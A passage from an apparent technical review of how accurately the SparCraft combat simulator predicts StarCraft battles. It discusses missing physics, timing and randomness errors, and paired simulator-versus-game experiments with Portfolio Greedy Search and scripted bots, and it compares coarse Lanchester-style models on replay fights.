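Here startAtk is the first frame on which isAttackFrame is true, and atkFrames is the number of frames from then until the damage. For a Dragoon, the paper gives 23 frames between attacks and 7 until damage, which leaves 16 free for movement. The paper defines atkFrames as the length of steps 6 to 9, but the formula needs only steps 6 and 7. A bot that used the longer span would hold its units in place longer than necessary, though it would not cancel their shots.

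If a bot orders a Dragoon to retreat just after it shoots, and the Dragoon takes the usual 6 frames to start, it moves for at most 10 of the 16 free frames, and fewer if it has to turn. A simulator that leaves out both the delay and the turn lets it retreat for all 16 frames, which is at least 60% longer.

The formula only partly solved the problem. Churchill and Buro report that the engine was not strictly deterministic and that they were still working on the timing. In 2017, Churchill and colleagues used a protected mode that blocks commands that would interrupt an attack, yet their bot still cancelled some of its Dragoons' shots. They describe Dragoons as notoriously erratic, with trouble finding paths and moving short distances.

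### Missing physics and wrong constants

SparCraft leaves out collisions, turning and acceleration. How much the missing collisions matter depends on the plan. The retreating marines described earlier blocked one another, but enemy units can also get in the way. In the 2017 fights, Churchill and colleagues saw the bot order Zealots straight through an enemy unit to reach a weaker one behind it, and the Zealots got stuck. A plan that switches targets often will run into this problem more than one that attacks the closest enemy. A bot can learn from BWAPI that a unit is stuck, but SparCraft has no rule that could use this information.

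SparCraft uses a fixed wait between moving and attacking, called the move penalty, to approximate the time a unit spends turning. In the real game, that time depends on the angle. A unit chasing an enemy already faces it, while a retreating unit has to turn around before firing. A penalty that is right for the retreating unit is therefore too long for the pursuer, and a penalty of zero lets units kite without losing any time to turning. The correct wait also depends on the unit type, since Wraiths, which fly, can fire without stopping.

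Switching targets may also take extra time. In the forum thread *extra time for switching targets*, players report that some units, most noticeably Dragoons, siege tanks and Reavers, need longer than their normal reload time to shoot at a new enemy after killing the last one. One player explains that most units have to play an opening animation first. The players give no measurements, but if they are right, a simulator that tracks only reload time overrates plans that spread shots over many weak enemies.

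SparCraft models attack range imprecisely, adding a fixed number of pixels to allow for the target's rectangular outline. If that number is too small, units walk closer than they need to and take fire on the way. If it is too large, the bot orders attacks on enemies that are still out of range, and its units may walk past other enemies to reach them. Churchill and colleagues think an accurate model would need a separate number for each pairing of attacker and target. Even that would not be exact, because a rectangle's corners are farther from its centre than its sides are. A Dragoon's outline is about 32 pixels square, so its sides are 16 pixels from the centre and its corners about 23.

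Published documentation can also give wrong constants. Blizzard's own strategy guide, the StarCraft Compendium's *High Ground and Cover*, gives a 70% chance of hitting a unit that stands among trees. StarCraft AI's *Chance to Hit*, a reference page for bot programmers, calls the corresponding 30% chance of a miss a common mistake. It gives the chance of a hit as 53.125%, both for targets in cover and for shots from low ground at high ground. A post on the forum Team Liquid gives the same rate, as 120 misses in 256. A programmer who used Blizzard's figure would overstate the firepower of an army shooting at such targets by about 32%. An error less than half that size reverses the square law's prediction for 15 units against 16.

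### Delays and gaps at the interface

A simulator with perfect physics would still make mistakes if the bot's commands reached the engine late. StarCraft collects commands into turns of several frames and carries out each turn's commands together, after a delay. In an example by the Team Liquid user imp42 (2017), turns last 2 frames and the delay is at most 6, so a command waits 5 or 6 frames depending on when in the turn the bot issued it.

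The same post applies this to a marine that runs into a stronger enemy group. If the marine retreats only when an enemy has it in range, it will take damage, because the command takes up to 6 frames to arrive and the marine needs another 4 or 5 to turn round. The bot should compare the marine's position 6 frames ahead with the enemy's position about 10 frames ahead, so it has to guess where the enemy will go.

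BWAPI's latency compensation can widen the gap between the simulator and the game. It changes a unit's reported status as soon as the bot issues a command, before the engine has carried it out. If a bot tells a worker to stop building, BWAPI reports the worker as idle while it is still building. A search that uses this report starts from a state that does not exist in the game. The post recommends turning the feature off.

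The type of command may affect timing too. According to StarCraft AI's *Unit Behaviour*, a unit under the order Hold Position fires its first shot sooner than one under Stop but its later shots more slowly, because it repeats a command to stop moving after each attack. This explanation may not be exact, according to the page. In the forum thread *marine rate of fire* (2023), one player reports a clear difference between the orders, but another tested them on a single target and found none.

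Information that BWAPI withholds can also change a forecast. If the fog of war hides three of 16 enemy marines, a bot with 15 marines simulates a fight of 15 against 13. By the square law, it predicts a win with between seven and eight survivors, but it would lose the real fight. For a visible enemy, the missing information is often the time of its last shot. If its reload time is 23 frames, the enemy may be ready to fire now or may need almost another second, and a plan to run a unit past it depends on which is true. A bot can estimate when the enemy last fired by watching for the attack animation, unless the enemy fired before coming into view.

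### Chance

StarCraft varies each weapon's reload time at random. According to StarCraft AI's *Abilities and Bullets*, the engine adds between −1 and +2 frames to the standard time. If the four whole numbers in that range are equally likely, the average addition is half a frame. Ten reloads then take an average of 5 frames longer than the standard time, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 frames. A plan that moves a unit out of range just before the enemy can fire again will sometimes be a frame too late.

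Shots at high ground or cover vary much more. Suppose 15 marines each fire once at a target on a hill, and seven hits kill it. They score eight hits on average, so the target always dies in a simulator that multiplies their damage by 0.53. In the game, if each shot hits or misses independently, the target survives about 22% of the time. On level ground, ranged units miss one shot in 256, and melee units never miss. According to the Team Liquid post on hit chances, a missed shot lands about 30 pixels short of its target, and area-effect weapons still do damage there.

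Units also start facing a random direction, which changes how long they take to fire their first shot. This probably matters more in experiments, where the map creates the armies just before they fight, than in matches, where units arrive facing the way they were walking. A program can read a unit's heading through BWAPI once the unit exists, but SparCraft has nowhere to store it.

Uriarte and Ontañón conclude that a perfect low-level model is impossible because reload times and misses are random. That is true if a perfect model has to predict the outcome of a single fight. A simulator could still draw its own random numbers with the right probabilities and estimate how often a plan wins, but this takes more time. SparCraft's playouts are deterministic, so one is enough for each assignment of scripts. With random playouts, estimating the win rate in an even fight with a standard error of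 0.05 takes 100. The 34 playouts that Portfolio Greedy Search needs for 15 units and two scripts would become 3,400. BWAPI can fix the game's random seed so that researchers can repeat a fight with the same chance events, but a bot in a match has no access to the seed.

### The opponent

The bot's guess about the enemy is another source of error. In 2012, Churchill and Buro did not know the combat rules of StarCraft's built-in AI, so they chose AttackWeakest as the closest match, though the AI did not seem deterministic. In 2017, Churchill and colleagues gave the enemy units StarCraft's attack-move command and used AttackClosest to represent it in the simulator. The assumed enemy behavior affects which plan looks best. Pulling a wounded marine behind other units protects it from an enemy that shoots at whatever is closest, but a more flexible enemy might pursue it.

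Schneider and Buro's replay avoided this problem because they issued SparCraft's commands to both units. The errors they found therefore came from movement and timing, not from a wrong guess about the opponent.

### Which errors a better constant can repair

| Source of the error | Group | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Left-out physics | New mechanism: unit outlines and path-finding |
| Turning before firing | Left-out physics | A constant per type corrects the average; the exact time needs headings and turning speeds |
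| Acceleration | Left-out physics | Small new mechanism: two fitted numbers per type |
| Delay before moving | Wrong constant | Constant of about 6 frames |
| Range to the target's edge | Wrong constant | Constant per pair of types, or an exact calculation with the target's outline |
| Command latency | Interface timing | Constant, once the bot knows the match's settings |
| Cancelled shots | Interface timing | The bot has to track each attack; the simulator need not change |
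| Withheld information | Interface timing | Estimates of hidden units and reload times |
| Reload times and misses | Randomness | A constant corrects the average; the spread needs random playouts |
| Random initial heading | Randomness | New mechanism: headings in the simulator's state |
| Enemy behaviour | Wrong opponent model | New mechanism: a prediction of the enemy's policy |

The repairs that need only a constant leave SparCraft as fast as before, which helps to explain why researchers began with them. Simulating collisions would slow it down the most. To avoid some of the timing problems, Churchill and Buro suggested letting the search choose only among short sequences of commands that the game can carry out without slowing down attacks or movement. The bot then gives up some plans that might be good, but it can execute the ones it picks.

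### From pixels to lost fights

The replay is useful because it shows when an error occurs. A record of wins and losses could have shown that SparCraft was unreliable, but not that it went wrong whenever a unit started to move. However, the method finds only the errors that its test fight can produce. The duel had just one unit on each side, so it couldn't show how much marines on the same side block one another.

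Position errors of the same size can also have different effects, which an average over all units and frames doesn't show. Moving a marine by 24 pixels may change nothing if two groups of marines are well within range of each other, but the same error can determine whether a Dragoon survives when it is trying to stay just ahead of a Zealot.

Schneider and Buro expected the corrected model to give UAlbertaBot better long-term battle plans, but they did not test whether it won more fights in StarCraft. Their paper reports win rates only for fights inside SparCraft that compared different sets of movement directions for the search.

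## Paired experiments: the same fights in the simulator and in the game

To find out how many fights a program loses because simulated Dragoons drift from the real ones, someone has to run the same fights in the simulator and the game and count the wins, since the size of the drift alone doesn't show this. Churchill and Buro did this in 2012 with their first search method. Churchill and colleagues did it again in 2017 with Portfolio Greedy Search, running each fight more often and testing more scripts alongside the search.

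### Eight fights against the built-in AI

For the 2012 experiment, Churchill and Buro cut UAlbertaBot down to a version that only fights. It used alpha-beta search considering durations, with 5 milliseconds of search per frame. They built four fights as StarCraft maps. Two set ranged units against melee units: three Vultures against three Zealots, and two Dragoons against six Zerglings. The other two were symmetric, one with Dragoons and Zealots on both sides and one with only Dragoons. Four more maps repeated these fights with the units moved slightly out of their straight lines.

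The bot fought 200 times on each map against StarCraft's built-in AI. Churchill and Buro then ran the same fights in their simulator, with AttackWeakest in place of the built-in AI. They tested the search and, for comparison, the plain scripts AttackWeakest and Kiter. If a cell in the table below has two numbers, the second is for the map with the shifted units.

| Fight | Search, simulator | Search, game | AttackWeakest, simulator | AttackWeakest, game | Kiter, simulator | Kiter, game |
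|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vultures against Zealots | 1.00 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Dragoons against Zerglings | 1.00 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.94, 0.89 |
| Dragoons and Zealots on both sides | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0 | 0.14, 0.09 |
| Dragoons on both sides | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.58, 0.55 | 0 | 0.11, 0.08 |
| Average of all eight | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

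The search's average score was 0.16 lower in the game than in the simulator, while the two scripts' averages hardly changed. These averages exaggerate the contrast because scores can only range from 0 to 1.00. The search already scored 1.00 in the simulator, so it could not do better in the game. Kiter's average stayed steady partly because it scored slightly lower in the four fights it had won in the simulator and slightly higher in the four it had lost.

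A fairer comparison uses only the four fights against melee units, where the search and Kiter both scored 1.00 in the simulator. In the game, the search averaged 0.73 and Kiter 0.95. Because both started from the same simulated score, the limit at 1.00 cannot explain the difference. The simulated scores gave no reason to prefer Kiter, although it was clearly better in the game.

Churchill and Buro did not test why the search lost more. They name the timing of actions as their main unsolved problem, and kiting depends on timing. Kiter backs away whenever its weapon is reloading, whether or not an enemy is close. A search can look for the retreat that gives up the least firing time in the simulator, which may leave only a frame or two to spare. The real unit needs about six frames to start moving, so such a plan would fail more often than Kiter's crude rule, which leaves a large margin.

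The search was still the best choice for a bot that doesn't know in advance which kind of fight it will meet. It scored at least 0.65 in every kind of fight, while Kiter averaged about 0.11 in the symmetric fights in the game and AttackWeakest never won against melee units.

### Four fights with Portfolio Greedy Search

The 2017 experiment used four fights. In one, each side had two Dragoons and three Zealots. The others set five Marines against five, 15 Marines against 16, and 15 Wraiths against 17. The two groups appeared out of range of each other, and the enemy group walked over and attacked. Each player fought 1,000 times on each map.

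Portfolio Greedy Search had 10 milliseconds per decision and chose among three scripts. All three target the weakest enemy, break ties by choosing the closest, and avoid overkill. They differ in movement: one stands still while reloading, one kites, and one never leaves its starting position. Churchill and colleagues also tested each of these scripts alone, along with AttackClosest. Before every fight in the game, the bot copied the starting position into SparCraft and simulated the whole fight there. The table lists the simulated score first and the in-game score second.

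| Player | 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots a side | 5 marines against 5 | 15 marines against 16 | 15 Wraiths against 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio Greedy Search | 1.00 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.22 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| Attack weakest | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.53 | 1.00 → 0.26 | 1.00 → 0.23 |
| Attack weakest and kite | 0 → 0.35 | 0 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Attack weakest and hold position | 0 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.79 | 0 → 0.08 | 0 → 0.06 |
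| AttackClosest | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0 → 0.55 | 0 → 0.10 |

The largest errors are in the fight between 15 and 16 marines. The kiting script described at the start fell from 1.00 in SparCraft to 0.01 in the game, and Portfolio Greedy Search fell almost as far. Churchill and colleagues attribute the search's fall to plans that move marines on top of one another to reach the enemy, which works only in SparCraft. In the game, the search did slightly worse than the simplest of its own scripts and much worse than AttackClosest, which was not in its portfolio. Adding AttackClosest would probably not have helped much, because it lost in SparCraft.

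The bot also lost some of the five-marine fights because of collisions. Some marines ran into each other in their first steps, and that small disadvantage was enough to lose an even fight. With only five marines there is more room to move, and the search still scored 0.88.

The simulator can also underestimate a plan. Five marines holding their position lost every simulated fight but scored 0.79 in the game. Churchill and colleagues do not explain this, but collisions may again be the reason. Marines that stay still cannot bump into each other, while the attackers have to walk in and may get in each other's way. In SparCraft, the attackers can all come into range together. With 15 marines, holding position scored only 0.08 in the game, perhaps because marines at the back of a large group never get close enough to shoot.

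Underrating a plan can do as much harm as overrating one, but it is harder to notice. If a bot tries a bad plan that won in its simulator, it loses and its programmer can look for the cause, but the bot never tries a good plan that lost in the simulator. Churchill and colleagues found the error with the five marines only because they ran every script in the game, including those that SparCraft predicted would lose.

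In the fight with Dragoons and Zealots, the search lost points because of the cancelled shots and stuck Zealots described earlier. It still scored 0.72, while none of its scripts scored above 0.39 alone. Mixing scripts helped even with a faulty model, for instance by giving the Dragoons and the Zealots different roles.

Wraiths fly, so they do not collide, and they can fire without stopping. SparCraft's largest omission, collisions, therefore does not matter in this fight, and the search scored 0.94 in the game, the highest of any player. Kiting alone scored 0.88. For four of the five players, the simulated score was within 0.12 of the score in the game.

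The exception is the script that attacks the weakest Wraith and does not kite. It won every simulated fight but scored only 0.23 in the game. Collisions cannot explain this, and Churchill and colleagues offer no other reason. SparCraft must have at least one more error that matters for flying units. The search did well anyway, apparently because the plans it chose did not depend on that error.

Averaged over the five players, the gap between the simulated score and the score in the game was 0.22 for Wraiths, 0.31 for five marines, 0.37 for Dragoons and Zealots, and 0.63 for the large marine fight. The gap was smallest for the flying units and largest for the most crowded ground fight, which fits the explanation that collisions cause most of it.

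### Separating translation losses from bad plans

A low score in the game can mean that the search chose a bad plan, or that the bot failed to carry out a good one. AttackClosest helps tell these apart because it does no planning. If the same rule does worse when the bot runs it through SparCraft than when a program sends its commands straight to the game, the loss must come from translating game states into SparCraft and actions back into commands.

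With five marines, AttackClosest scored 0.94 when run directly and 0.42 when run through SparCraft. Neither version used search, so bad planning cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference arose because SparCraft's version sent the marines into each other on their first steps. In the fight with Dragoons and Zealots, where the score dropped from 0.67 to 0.13, Churchill and colleagues saw cancelled shots and blocked Zealots.

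The comparison may be uneven, because Churchill and colleagues probably took some of their scores from an earlier paper, *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016). All 16 scores in the 2017 paper for the directly run scripts and the learned policy match the earlier ones to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the fights had been run again. In the earlier tests, each script gave new orders at fixed intervals, and Usunier and colleagues tried six intervals between 5 and 17 frames and reported the best results. The scripts run through SparCraft may not have been tuned this way. This could explain part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.42, but probably not all of it, since Usunier and colleagues saw only smooth changes in performance as they varied the interval.

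Their paper also includes a baseline that sends no orders, which leaves the game's built-in AI in control of the units. The table compares this baseline with the other players. All scores are from the game.

| Fight | No orders | AttackClosest, direct | AttackClosest, through SparCraft | Portfolio Greedy Search | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots a side | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
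| 5 marines against 5 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 15 marines against 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

In the large marine fight, the side with 15 marines wins 81% of the time without any help from a bot, despite having one marine fewer than its opponent. Usunier and colleagues point out that this side is defending, which should be easier than walking into the enemy's fire. When Portfolio Greedy Search controls the same marines, they usually lose.

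In that fight, the score falls by 0.26 when the bot runs AttackClosest through SparCraft, and by another 0.33 when Portfolio Greedy Search replaces AttackClosest. Translation and planning therefore seem to contribute about equally to the loss. In the other three fights, the search did far better than AttackClosest run through the same translation. With five marines, the search scored 0.88 and AttackClosest scored 0.42, so a plan that suits the game can still do well despite losses in translation.

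Some evidence about collisions also comes from tests that do not involve SparCraft. With five marines, directly run scripts that attack the closest and the weakest enemy score 0.94 and 0.96. With 15, attacking the closest scores 0.81 and attacking the weakest only 0.10. Usunier and colleagues attribute part of this drop to overkill, and a version of the weakest-enemy script that avoids overkill scores 0.68. They also note that attacking the closest enemy requires less movement and so causes fewer collisions. In a crowded fight, then, plans with a lot of movement do badly in the real engine whichever program issues the commands.

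### Planning in the simulator against learning in the game

The learned policy in the table is a neural network that Usunier and colleagues trained by having it fight in StarCraft itself, without a simulator, so its training included collisions, turning and cancelled shots. It beat Portfolio Greedy Search in all three ground fights, by 0.18 with Dragoons and Zealots, 0.12 with five marines and 0.57 with 15 marines, but lost by 0.45 with Wraiths.

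The Wraith result may depend on movement. Usunier and colleagues report that none of their networks learned to move units efficiently, for example by pulling a badly damaged unit out of the fight. Their policy also kept assigning too many Wraiths to one target, although six are enough to destroy another Wraith. Portfolio Greedy Search has kiting and a no-overkill rule built into its scripts. Kiting alone scored 0.88 with Wraiths, which suggests that the search succeeded mostly through movement the network had not learned.

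Simple scripts also scored higher than the search in ground fights. Run directly, the script that attacks the weakest enemy scored 0.83 with Dragoons and Zealots, compared with 0.72 for the search, and 0.96 with five marines, compared with 0.88. In the large marine fight, AttackClosest scored 0.81, slightly more than the learned policy. Churchill and colleagues conclude that simple scripts seem difficult to outperform in large ground battles because collisions get in the way of clever movement.

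According to Usunier and colleagues, a human expert can win all of these fights every time by concentrating fire and moving damaged units away. Pulling back a wounded marine is therefore a good idea in the real game if its path is clear, but a planner using SparCraft cannot distinguish such a retreat from one that other units will block.

Usunier and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the four fights and tested it on the same fight. The search needs no training, but Churchill and colleagues had tuned SparCraft's constants on similar fights. The comparison therefore shows how well each method does after its developers have prepared it for a particular kind of battle, and is weaker evidence of how either would handle an unfamiliar kind.

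### Two constants and more search time

To find out how much the constants matter, Churchill and colleagues varied two of them and tested Portfolio Greedy Search in the game with each setting. They again ran 1,000 fights for every combination of setting and scenario, but limited the search to 5 milliseconds to save time.

They tried values from 0 to 16 frames for the move penalty, the wait between moving and attacking. Changing it from 6 to 8 frames (a twelfth of a second) changed the score with five marines by 0.32 but had no noticeable effect in any other fight they tested. With a penalty of 0, the Dragoons kited for the whole battle because in the simulator they could attack immediately after moving. In the game, they lost so much time turning around that they did far less damage.

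The experiments varied the range addition, the number of extra pixels on every weapon's range, from 0 to 64. Every fight went very badly at 0, including the one with Wraiths, and scores were good between 24 and 40. A simulator can therefore model collisions correctly, as SparCraft does for flying units like Wraiths, and still produce useless plans because one number is wrong.

A setting that wins fights is not necessarily the most accurate one. A higher move penalty makes the search avoid movement, and in a ground fight less movement also means fewer collisions. The best penalty for marines might be longer than the time they really take to turn, because it also compensates for the collisions SparCraft leaves out. A penalty chosen this way could fail in a fight where the excess doesn't match the effect of collisions. It might also need changing if someone added collisions to SparCraft.

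Churchill and colleagues also gave the search up to 40 milliseconds instead of 10, but its results in the game did not improve significantly. They took this as a sign that the simulator's inaccuracy was limiting the search. That explanation is plausible, because the simulator ignores collisions between marines, and searching longer doesn't correct that error. The search was already winning every fight in the simulator, so its score there could not improve.

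Another, simpler reason may be that the search makes one pass over the units and then stops. By the curve that Churchill and Buro fitted to their running times in 2013, a full search takes about 15 milliseconds with 15 units a side and only a few with five. These times are only a rough guide to the 2017 version, which had three scripts instead of two but ran on a newer processor and cut off its playouts after 100 turns. If Churchill and colleagues kept the limit of one pass, most of the extra time would have gone unused in the smaller fights. A test with several passes would have given stronger evidence that the model was at fault.

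### How much the scores can show

The 1,000 fights in the game determine each score to within about 0.03. The 1,000 simulated fights give no more information than one would, because SparCraft is deterministic. The same script from the same position always gives the same result, so every simulated score in the 2017 table is 0, 0.50 or 1.00.

A score of 1.00 also doesn't show how close the simulated fight was. The score is the same whether one marine survives in SparCraft or ten, even though a tiny error could reverse the narrow win and only a serious one could reverse the other. Recording the hit points left at the end of each simulated fight would have helped, as would repeating the simulation with slightly different starting positions.

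In both experiments, the simulated enemy only resembled the real one, so part of the gap may come from the enemy's behaviour rather than from physics. In the 2012 experiment, when the bot used the same AttackWeakest script as its simulated enemy, the symmetric fights ended even in the simulator, but the bot scored between 0.55 and 0.61 in the game. Either the built-in AI followed a somewhat different and weaker rule, or the game's physics put it at a disadvantage. These scores are not enough to tell which.

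The 2017 results probably make the gap between SparCraft and the game look a little smaller than it would be in fights that nobody used for tuning. Churchill and colleagues chose their constants after earlier trials much like their parameter sweep. A setting chosen for its good scores will tend to do worse in new fights, for the same reason that the plan with the highest estimate tends to do worse than its estimate.

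Four fights are too few to prove what caused the gap. Churchill and colleagues identified the causes mainly by watching the battles, which gives good evidence that marines collided but not of how many fights they lost because of it. Comparing marines with wraiths doesn't isolate the effect of collisions either, because wraiths not only fly but are also faster and fire on the move. A direct test would add collisions to SparCraft, change nothing else, and measure how much of the gap disappears.

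### Rankings from the simulator alone

Much of the research on combat search, including the 2013 paper that introduced Portfolio Greedy Search, has no results from the game. *Portfolio Online Evolution in StarCraft* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that improves its assignment of scripts by random mutation and selection, and can give each unit a different script for each of its next few moves. The method beat Portfolio Greedy Search in about 75% of fights, all of them in JarCraft, a translation of SparCraft into another programming language. Like SparCraft, JarCraft leaves out collisions. Wang and colleagues say that a test in the actual game would be very valuable.

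*Stratified Strategy Selection for Unit Control in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Lelis, 2017) introduced a search that saves time by choosing one script for each group of similar units instead of one for each unit. Units belong to the same group if they have the same weapon range and damage and roughly the same share of their hit points left. For example, all badly wounded Dragoons might retreat while the healthy ones keep shooting.

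Lelis ran 16 scenarios in SparCraft, with 4 to 56 units a side and 1,000 fights for each pair of methods. With eight Zealots and eight Dragoons a side, Stratified Strategy Selection won 91% of its fights against Portfolio Greedy Search and 92% against the method of Wang and colleagues. In the largest battles with only Zealots, it won every fight against both methods. An improved version, which uses broader groups when time is short, did even better in the largest mixed battles.

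These results show which method plans better in SparCraft, but they are weaker evidence about StarCraft, because one method may gain more than another from errors in the simulator's rules. In the 2017 paired experiment with 15 marines, Portfolio Greedy Search and the kiting script did far better than AttackClosest in SparCraft but worse than it in the game. In the 2012 experiment, the search and Kiter scored equally in the simulator, but Kiter was clearly better in the game.

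One of the scripts that Lelis used, called Cluster, gives a particular reason for doubt. It moves a unit toward the average position of all friendly units and makes it wait there. In SparCraft, a whole army can stand on that one point. In the game, 28 Dragoons would need a block about 170 pixels wide even if they stood edge to edge, and they would have to push past one another to form it.

Cluster also seems to have affected the ranking. The original Portfolio Greedy Search almost never picks Cluster. Its playouts assume that a unit keeps the same script until the end, and a unit that follows Cluster never attacks. Lelis changed the playouts so that a unit follows its script only for the first move and then starts attacking. With this change alone, Portfolio Greedy Search won at least 72% of its fights against the original version in every scenario, and at least 97% in the three larger battles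 between Zealots. Lelis suggests that the gain came from using scripts such as Cluster well. If so, some of the gain may depend on units standing on top of each other, and the same could be true of Stratified Strategy Selection, which uses the same playouts.

The choice of units makes the problem worse. Churchill and Buro, Wang and colleagues, and Lelis all tested their methods on ground units, which collide, mostly Zealots, Dragoons, Zerglings and Marines. Many of their battles were also larger than the one in which Portfolio Greedy Search fell from 1.00 to 0.22. None of the three papers includes a fight between flying units, where SparCraft's predictions were closest to the game.

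The rankings may still be partly right. In three of the four 2017 fights, Portfolio Greedy Search did better in the game than any of its scripts alone, so the benefit of searching carried over even though the scores did not. A better search might keep some of its advantage in StarCraft, but nobody can tell from the simulated results how much, or whether the methods would rank in the same order.

Lelis chose SparCraft because the original game has no efficient forward model. That is a good reason to plan in a simulator, but the test fights don't have to take place there too. Churchill and colleagues planned in SparCraft and fought in StarCraft, and the newer methods could be tested the same way. Lelis left tests with collisions and acceleration to future work.

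## Tests against recorded human games: predicting who wins a fight

Staging new fights in StarCraft takes time, but players have already saved recordings, called replays, of many thousands of fights. Researchers can use a replay to compare a model's forecast of a fight with how it ended. Uriarte and Ontañón did this in 2016 with 600 replays of games between skilled players, 100 for each pairing of the game's three races. A replay file contains only the players' commands, so Uriarte and Ontañón had to rerun every game in StarCraft and record the units' positions and hit points through BWAPI.

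### Where a fight starts and ends

Earlier researchers had started a fight at the first death. That is too late if a ranged unit has spent half a minute wearing down a melee unit by kiting, because the record would show only an easy kill. Uriarte and Ontañón started a fight as soon as a military unit was aggressive or exposed. An aggressive unit has an order to attack or is inside a transport, and an exposed unit is within range of an aggressive enemy. They counted as participants the units in attack range of the one that set off the fight, and then every unit in range of any of those.

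A fight ended when one army was dead, when nobody had attacked for 144 frames (six seconds), when new units joined in, or when the game finished. The tests of the models used only fights in which one army died. They also left out fights with Vulture mines, which can hurt their owner's units, and fights in which one army never fought back. This left 6,066 fights. SparCraft supports the unit types in 4,558 of them.

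The filter removes nearly all fights. In *Automatic Learning of Combat Models for RTS Games*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2015) sorted the fights in 99 replays by the same four endings. Fewer than 4% ended with one army destroyed, while about 60% ended because reinforcements arrived and 36% because both sides stopped attacking. The fights in the 2016 test were also small and short, averaging 9.4 units across both sides combined and lasting about seven seconds.

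### Three models without movement

Uriarte and Ontañón compared SparCraft with three much coarser models in which units have hit points and deal damage but never move. Each model needs a damage rate for every type of unit, in hit points per frame, and a target order that determines which enemies die first.

The first model applies Lanchester's square law to mixed armies by averaging the damage rates and hit points of each army's units. If d_A is the average damage rate of army A's units and h_B is the average hit points of army B's units, one unit of A kills units of B at the rate α = d_A/h_B. Likewise, one unit of B kills units of A at the rate β = d_B/h_A. The law then gives the winner and the number of survivors, and the model uses the target order to determine which units survive.

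The second model assumes that each army keeps dealing damage at its initial rate, no matter how many units it loses. The time army A needs to destroy army B is B's total hit points divided by A's total damage rate, and the army that needs less time wins. The model calculates this separately for flying and ground units because many weapons can hit only one kind.

If every unit can attack every enemy, this model always predicts the same winner as the first, even though it assumes constant damage. In both, the winner is the army with the larger product of total hit points and total damage rate. The two models can still give different predictions for how long the fight lasts and how many units survive.

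The third model reduces the damage an army deals each time it loses a unit. Suppose four units of army A fight three of army B, and every unit has 60 hit points and deals 1 damage per frame. Each army fires at one enemy at a time. At each step, the model calculates which target dies first, removes it, and subtracts the damage taken by then from the other target's hit points.

| Units of A and B | Frames A needs for its kill | Frames B needs for its kill | Result |
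|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 60/4 = 15 | 60/3 = 20 | B loses a unit; A's damaged unit has 15 hit points left |
| 4 and 2 | 60/4 = 15 | 15/2 = 7.5 | A loses that unit; B's damaged unit has 30 left |
| 3 and 2 | 30/3 = 10 | 60/2 = 30 | B loses that unit; A's next target has 40 left |
| 3 and 1 | 60/3 = 20 | 40/1 = 40 | B loses its last unit; A's damaged unit has 20 left |

Army A wins after 52.5 frames with three units alive. The constant-damage model predicts that A wins after 45 frames with two units alive, because in that model B's three units keep shooting at full strength until the end. The Lanchester model predicts about 2.6 survivors after 58 frames.

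### Damage rates from the rules and from replays

Uriarte and Ontañón tried to learn each unit's effective damage rate from the replays, because dividing a weapon's published damage by its published reload time doesn't account for the time a unit spends walking, turning and waiting behind others. Whenever a unit died, they split its starting hit points and shields equally among the enemies able to attack it, and counted the frames since the previous death on its side. If a unit with 60 hit points died 20 frames after the previous one, with three enemies able to attack it, each enemy got credit for 20 damage in 20 frames. Adding up these credits over all fights gave a rate for each type of unit against each other type.

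They learned the target order in a similar way. In each fight, a unit type scored more points the earlier its first unit died, and its average score across fights set its place in the order. For comparison, they tried a random order and one that puts expensive units first.

The table gives results for the 4,558 fights that SparCraft can simulate. The coarse models in it use the learned target order. Uriarte and Ontañón tested each model that learned from replays only on fights they had kept out of its training data.

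| Model | Winner predicted | Final-state similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SparCraft, AttackClosest | 88.02% | 0.865 |
| SparCraft, kiting against the closest enemy | 84.69% | 0.856 |
| Lanchester, rates from statistics | 94.45% | 0.917 |
| Lanchester, learned rates | 91.33% | 0.887 |
| Constant damage, rates from statistics | 94.12% | 0.911 |
| Constant damage, learned rates | 91.05% | 0.877 |
| Falling damage, rates from statistics | 93.77% | 0.912 |
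| Falling damage, learned rates | 92.21% | 0.895 |

SparCraft predicted the wrong winner in about 546 fights, compared with about 253 for the best coarse model. The coarse models were also 19 to 145 times faster. However, Uriarte and Ontañón point out that SparCraft is meant to search for individual units' actions, which none of the coarse models can do.

Final-state similarity is 1 minus the error in the predicted number of surviving units, taken as a fraction of the number at the start. In a fight with ten units, a score of 0.917 means an average error of about 0.8 units, and 0.865 means an error of about 1.3. Under the published formula, a model could predict the wrong winner and still get a perfect score if it predicted the right number of survivors. The actual calculation probably also took into account which units survived, because the Lanchester model's scores change slightly with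 the target order, which affects which units survive but not how many.

The rates from the game's statistics gave better predictions than the learned ones in all three models. The learned rates may have done worse because dividing credit equally gives a unit at the back as much as one that fired the whole time, which makes strong and weak units look more alike. Uriarte and Ontañón recommend learned rates mainly for games that don't publish their statistics. The learned target order was more useful, particularly in fights where both armies contained several types of unit, which were the hardest to predict.

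SparCraft did better in the 2015 version of the study. On the 328 fights it could simulate, it scored 0.891 with AttackClosest, compared with 0.885 for the falling-damage model with learned rates. That version used a different similarity measure, which penalises errors more for unit types with few units, and included only two of the six pairings of races. SparCraft's disadvantage may therefore depend on the fights and the measure. It was much slower in both versions.

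### Wrong physics or different players

Uriarte and Ontañón suggest that SparCraft did worse because its scripts do not control units the way people do. A human player might pull back a wounded Dragoon, split an army in two or chase a transport, and no script in the test did any of these.

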